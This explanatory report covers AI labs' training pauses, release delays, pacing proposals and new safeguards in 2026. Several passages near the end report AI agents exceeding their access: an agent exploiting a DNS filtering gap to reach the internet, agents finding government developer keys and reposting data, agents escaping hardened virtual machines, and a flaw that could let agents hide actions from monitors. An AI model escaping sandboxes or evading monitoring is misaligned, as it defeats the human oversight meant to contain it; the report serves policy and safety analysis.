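We can calculate an upper limit on how much a wait would slow progress. Suppose that a company needs 90 days to turn one generation of models into the next, and that each generation brings the same amount of progress. Suppose also that the work requires the newest model, so nothing useful happens during the wait. A 14-day wait then lengthens the cycle from 90 days to 104, which slows progress by about 13% (1 − 90/104). A 60-day wait slows it by 40% and a 90-day wait by 50%.

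The least realistic assumption is that no other work gets done during the wait. Researchers can design experiments, prepare data and keep using the previous model. Suppose the previous model lets them work two-thirds as fast as the new one would. In the two weeks, they then do 9.3 days' worth of work (14 × ⅔) and lose 4.7 days. The cycle takes 94.7 days, a slowdown of about 5%.

The last column of the table uses the first set of assumptions but shortens the cycle to 30 days, as might happen if AI took over more of the research.

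| Wait | 90-day cycle, no work during the wait | 90-day cycle, older model fills in | 30-day cycle, no work during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13% slower | 5% slower | 32% slower |
| 60 days | 40% slower | 18% slower | 67% slower |
| 90 days | 50% slower | 25% slower | 75% slower |

The same 14 days matter much more when the cycle is short. If each generation had to wait for the one before it, a 14-day rule would allow at most 26 generations a year and a 90-day rule about four, however fast the AI worked. This is the best argument for starting with a wait that seems trivial, since it would slow a runaway process far more than it slows today's work. A company could still get around the rule by making bigger jumps between generations.

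Lifland reached smaller figures with a more detailed model of AI progress. He predicts that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if applied throughout the period of rapid acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

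The pretraining delay has a much smaller effect in his model. Six weeks without pretraining postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would be less than half of the six weeks. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic's weights are harder to steal in January than they were in November.

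### Critics who wanted a longer delay

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström made his own calculation of the delay in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If there are six more generations of Claude between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic loses control, six waits of 14 days would give humanity 84 more days. He assumed, as in the table's first column, that no progress happens while the company waits. The same calculation with waits of 60 to 90 days gives 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year or more that Amodei hoped for in September.

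Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog at 90 km/h near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but after reading the new essay he revised this to 85. That would be a slowdown of about 6%, close to the 5% in the table for a company that uses its older model in the meantime.

Häggström's main complaint was that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but will not adopt it unless competitors do too. Häggström believes that a company on course to destroy the world should delay unconditionally. Others were having the same argument about a strategy called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander had written against it, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin had replied in its favour.

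Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but doubted its main premise. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small" and said little about agreements with other countries. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would require many years of slower development, far more than America's lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

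Lifland's plan addresses a problem that a domestic slowdown does not, but it starts with a sacrifice that China might not match. Amodei's plan is easier to start but might end before safety research is finished.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, went through the text section by section and also began with its premise, which he described as a belief that careful operations and moderate caution can make AI safe enough. He accepted that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he did not think Amodei had made the case that they would do the same for much more powerful ones.

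Mowshowitz was similarly unconvinced by the "race to the top", Amodei's term for using competition to spread good practices. Amodei said that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz liked the mechanism, though he wondered whether some candidates name a practice only to fit in at Anthropic. His larger objection was that the race to the top also speeds up the race to superintelligence, and that Anthropic's idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate".

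Mowshowitz agreed with much of the legal programme. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new rules. He also wants any federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can exceed. Mowshowitz would allow federal law to override state rules on ordinary matters such as deepfakes or content labelling, but hardly at all on frontier models.

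### OpenAI's limit and the investors' response

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which developers would raise only as they proved their safeguards. They also called for shared safety standards, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

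The OpenAI essay is closer to Amodei's pacing principle than to his waiting period, because it ties greater capability to better safeguards. The main difference is enforcement. Amodei wants an agency that can stop a training run, while Parekh notes that the essay gives government no role and includes neither a waiting period nor a means of enforcement. OpenAI did disclose a further pause of its own, a September delay in training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission.

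Both proposals depend on measuring capability. Amodei credited OpenAI with a new metric based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A shared metric would make it harder for a company to claim that a new model did not advance the frontier, but one based on text prediction would not directly measure specific abilities such as breaking into a computer network.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, according to The Straits Times. That was 19% above the offering price of $83, which they had fallen below the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors viewed the announcement, especially when rumours of an encryption breakthrough were also circulating. But it suggests that a public company can delay a training run by six weeks without alarming its shareholders, and that fear of their reaction is a poor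 excuse for refusing to delay. A 90-day wait that only Anthropic observed would be a harder test of shareholders' tolerance.

### The leaked draft bill

A leak six weeks earlier made many safety advocates doubt that Anthropic would fight for the laws in the essay. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the draft would have let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

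The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The companies could pay evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk. A court could then halt the model for 45 days, Rijo reported in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026).

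| Subject | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | An imminent risk above a fixed level of harm | An unacceptable risk to the public, or capabilities that outrun the safeguards |
| What the government could block | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |
| Outside evaluators | Periodic evaluations | Employee-like access |
| Speed limit | None reported | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first |
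| State laws | Overrides some of them | Mainly leaves states free to go further |

The word "imminent" made the draft much weaker. A company might train a model that could take over thousands of computers and keep it in a secure laboratory, with no plan to release it. The model would pose a serious risk if it escaped or someone stole it, but officials would struggle to prove that either was about to happen. Under the November principles, they could act because the safeguards did not match the model's abilities.

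Shakeel Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thought it might even make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. He also feared that passing a weak law would use up Congress's willingness to act. Anthropic first defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June. By 20 October it had promised to revise the text, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

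The argument resumed in early December, when a critic on X questioned whether Anthropic would really support strong rules. Amodei's reply appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) ("Training Claude while putting the brakes on AI?"). He conceded that Anthropic should not have presented the October document in a form that looked like a complete bill, and that its provisions for overriding state law were too broad. He denied that the company had given up on stricter regulation. He wrote that it had tried to get the strongest rules that were politically possible, and that both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates had attacked it for that.

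His explanation is plausible for the modest bill in October, when Republicans controlled Congress. It is less convincing on state law, because a company that only wanted the strongest achievable federal rules had no safety reason to weaken the states' rules. The company might have offered this concession to win votes, but it would also have benefited from having fewer laws to obey.

Amodei promised that Anthropic would support all five principles from the November essay, with federal law mainly setting minimum standards that states could exceed. He also promised that it would back state and federal bills that fit the principles and push for amendments to those that did not. He expected the next few months to be busy for AI legislation and said he would be deeply involved. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are already preparing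 a comprehensive AI bill, though it would still need Trump's signature.

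## Whether release timing and company practice have changed

Between April and early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily held back a model or a training run nine times, and the American government caused two more delays. Most of the holds lasted weeks. They delayed the two companies, but there is little sign that frontier AI as a whole advanced more slowly.

### The holds from April to December

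Some of these holds overlap. "None named" means that the company named no outside body that had confirmed the hold.

| When (2026) | Company and model or run | Stage held | Length | Stated reason | Who decided | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 7 April | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | General release | About two months | Time to fix software flaws | Anthropic | Publicly visible |
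| April | Anthropic, reinforcement learning environments | Changes to the environments | About a month | Problems in the environments | Anthropic | None named |
| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic, its two most advanced models | Use by customers | 19 days | An issue that Amazon had raised | US government | Publicly visible |
| By July | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Wide release | Not stated | Government request | OpenAI, at the government's request | Publicly visible |
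| July to August | OpenAI, latest models intended for release | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | None named |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI, largest planned run, for future versions of Astra | Reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Higher safety and security requirements | OpenAI | None named |
| From 7 August | OpenAI, Astra | Release and parts of development | Some weeks | Possible Critical cyber ability | OpenAI | Release delay publicly visible |
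| Summer | Anthropic, unreleased models | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Incidents involving Claude | Anthropic | None named |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI, most capable models | Training, testing and other use with tools | 11 days at most | An agent reached the internet | OpenAI | None named |
| November to January | Anthropic, next model | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Security of the weights, and alignment | Anthropic | None named |
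| Disclosed 30 November | Anthropic, new frontier models | General release | No end date | Better detection of misuse | Anthropic | Publicly visible |

Anthropic withheld Mythos for an estimated 56 to 66 days. It was still withholding the model on 2 June but, according to The Next Web, had released it by the time the government intervened on 12 June.

The public can see that a company has not released a model. Training pauses are not publicly visible, so the only public evidence for each training hold in the table is the company's own statement.

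No first-hand source confirms a comparable hold at Google, Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. They may have held work back without announcing it, since the Seoul commitments do not require companies to disclose a halt. The table is therefore more reliable as a record of disclosed holds than as a measure of each company's caution.

### How long OpenAI stopped in September

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents was training on a search task that used an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which turns web addresses into network locations, and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's account of the incident. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters'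 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The wider pause probably lasted five or six days. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to halt development hours after it made another disclosure on Friday 25 September. Only the run in which the incident happened could have stopped for the full 11 days since the incident.

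The other disclosure was about agents that behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. Some found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Others took public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Condon's headline links the pause to these cases, but OpenAI attributes the pause to the gap in its internet controls.

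The pause was short, but it suggests that OpenAI had become quicker to stop. In late June, its staff let a test continue after an alert about the agents' message board. In September, OpenAI stopped a whole category of work after a single agent reached a chatbot. It also announced the pause while it was still in force, early enough for a rival to respond with a pause of its own. Anthropic had disclosed its summer pause only after most of the training had resumed.

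OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. If more capable models cause more incidents, pauses could become more frequent even as progress gets faster. The number of pauses is therefore a poor measure of whether development has slowed.

### Delays the government caused

An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

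A 30-day government review can delay a release by less than 30 days, because it can overlap with the company's own safety work. If that work needs five more weeks, the government can finish its review in the meantime, but if the model is otherwise ready, the review could delay the release by the full 30 days. It is hard to say which is more common, because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework as of early November, according to The Information.

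The June order against Anthropic was much less voluntary. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting at Trump's direction, called Amodei on 12 June to say that a letter imposing sweeping export controls was on its way. Amodei called back that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and the models returned on 1 July after nearly three weeks of work with several agencies.

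The government's intervention lasted longer than OpenAI's two-week pause in training, but it applied to only one company. Cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same problem that Amazon had raised about Anthropic's. If they were right, the order gave Anthropic's rivals an advantage without removing the danger.

OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both this delay and Anthropic's affected access to a finished model, so neither is evidence that the companies had become more cautious or were training more slowly.

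Astra is harder to classify. Axios reported that OpenAI delayed it under its own safety framework and voluntarily informed the White House, but this came two months after the government had forced a competitor's models offline. Fortune (2026) reported that the government was also among the first to get access to Astra.

Officials did not want to slow the whole field. In late September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

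### Whether releases came more slowly

One way to test whether release timing has changed is to compare the gaps between major releases before and after Amodei's essay of 12 September. This is difficult partly because the companies increasingly introduce models in stages, which makes it hard to decide what counts as a release.

| Company | Model | Dated milestone in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview | Selected organisations from 7 April; general release between 2 and 12 June |
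| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | Limited at first; public by late July |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Still unreleased on 1 September; small group of testers first |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | In use by October |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Public by early December |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Public by early December |
| Google | Gemini 4 | Public by early December |

These milestones set bounds on some of the gaps but do not give exact intervals. The count for Mythos could start from the first outside access on 7 April, the general release in June or the return of Anthropic's top models on 1 July. The earliest and latest of these dates are 85 days apart, while only 84 days passed between Amodei's essay and 5 December. The choice of date could therefore create the appearance of a slowdown or hide a real one.

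OpenAI's releases show no obvious slowdown. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that Astra had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause after the Hugging Face attack and partly for extra safety work. Astra was still unreleased on 1 September, but despite the delay a later version was public by early December.

Even a complete list of release dates would be weak evidence of whether a company had slowed down. A company that released a major model every eight weeks on average, at random times, would average 1.5 releases in 84 days and have a 22% chance of releasing none. If it halved its pace, that chance would rise to 47%. A period of 84 days without a release would therefore be only about twice as likely if the company had halved its pace than if it had not slowed.

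Combining three such companies makes a slowdown easier to detect. At the old pace, they would average 4.5 releases between them, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 6%. At half that pace, the chance would be about 34%. These figures assume that the companies' delays are independent, but government reviews and security scares can delay several companies at once. That makes a quiet period more likely even if no company has decided to slow down.

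Releases also lag behind training. A model that came out in October had probably finished most of its training before Amodei's essay appeared. Anthropic's pretraining delay, from November to January, will affect its releases only later in 2027, if at all. The open-ended pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported on 30 November could have an effect sooner.

Outsiders could see the delays to Mythos and Astra, so there is good evidence that particular releases slipped. The evidence that the overall pace of releases has slowed since September is very weak.

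### What the training pauses slowed

The companies described their training pauses in enough detail to make them credible. OpenAI named the stage it had paused, said which work continued, and gave the date its largest run restarted. The companies also admitted security failures as well as delays, which a company looking for easy praise would have had little reason to invent.

If OpenAI's summer and September pauses affected the same runs, those runs were paused for 19 to 25 of the 72 days between OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack and 1 October, or roughly a quarter to a third of the time. Other work continued, and in August Axios summed up the position of OpenAI and Anthropic as "neither is stopping".

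It is also unclear how much of the paused work would otherwise have happened. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's paragraph on Anthropic's delay, and a reader called Archimedes asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next few weeks on their later training. If so, the company could announce a delay without changing its schedule.

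Another reader, Jacob Young, answered that faking a pause so publicly would be egregious and that someone would blow the whistle. The risk of whistleblowing offers some protection, though employees may not agree on what the original schedule was. Anthropic's staff transfers are better evidence that the pause is real. When a company moves senior model builders to safety work, it loses their work on new models, even if the training run was never going to start in November. METR's researchers inside Anthropic could compare the company's planned chip use with its actual use to check whether it delayed the run.

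The holds could have several other explanations. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentioned that cynics might attribute the summer's slowdown to the laboratories wanting to rein in their spending before going public, or to their having run out of computing capacity. A company short of chips may have to choose between training a new model and serving its customers, and it loses less by postponing the training.

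Anthropic's stock offering makes the November delay especially hard to interpret. The company raised $81 billion that month, as Ortutay noted, so it did not lack money for training. A reputation for caution might have appealed to some investors and worried others.

Security repairs explain most of the summer and September pauses. OpenAI would have needed to fix its systems even if nobody had proposed pacing. Amodei said that no incident had caused the pretraining delay, so it is the best evidence that the argument for pacing changed what a company did in training. However, it is a single case, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

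Amodei wrote that American frontier models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size. The more immediate risk for Anthropic was falling behind OpenAI or Google, whose models are usually much closer to its own.

### Computing power and automated research kept growing

The industry's capacity for faster progress kept growing during these holds. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity of all chips sold to date to run AI agents grew faster, increasing 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026).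 Epoch expects that pace to slow.

This growth can make up for part of a delay. Suppose a company's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and the company postpones a 90-day training run by six weeks. By the new start date, it has about 11% more computing power. If it can use all of that, the run takes 81 days and finishes 33 days late instead of 42.

Companies can use the same growth in computing power to run safeguards. A company whose computing power grows 2.5-fold a year needs about ten weeks to add the roughly 20% extra that OpenAI's new monitoring requires.

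Planned capital spending also rose. For 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total is up to $740 billion, about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reported for 2025. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) gave Bloomberg's count of future commitments by those four companies and Oracle, which include leases of up to 30 years.

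Companies order chips and data centres long before they use them, and they need them to serve customers as well as to train models, so these figures don't show that the calls for pacing were insincere. But spending on this scale gives the companies a strong financial reason to keep the equipment in use.

OpenAI's reports on automated research are more relevant to the danger that worries advocates of pacing. In September, the company said in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

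The agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, so people still had a good deal to do. But the overall success rate doubled in seven months, during which OpenAI paused some of its training twice.

Anthropic's models improved at research too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a group of 24 experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a six-week delay is half a doubling period, though much of the improvement may come from work that continues during the delay.

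Neither company said it intended to stop this progress. On the day Amodei announced the training delay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but also argued for limits on how far AI surpasses people. Evidence for continued acceleration is stronger than evidence for a slowdown because it includes measured performance as well as spending plans.

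### Safeguards and access changed most

The two companies changed their safeguards more clearly than their pace. OpenAI introduced wider monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For Astra, OpenAI extended the monitoring beyond training and testing to all use with tools. Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, Nolan reported.

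Access to new models also changed. Anthropic first offered Mythos to selected defenders, and OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers before admitting more. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attempts that succeeded was nearly four-fifths lower, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

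OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking. If the monitor flags an action by Astra as possibly unauthorized, a ChatGPT user may have to review it before the task continues. For programmers who use the model through their own software, the task stops.

The September incident showed that the new controls still had gaps. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Before resuming, the company had its strongest models try to break out of the improved environments. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.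 Its developers had fixed the root cause in the source code in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

Finding such flaws before restarting is better evidence of changed practice than a written promise to be careful, but it also shows how much the earlier safeguards had missed.

Outsiders could not examine the training pauses, but they have examined some of these safeguards. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year and found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. According to Reuters, OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.
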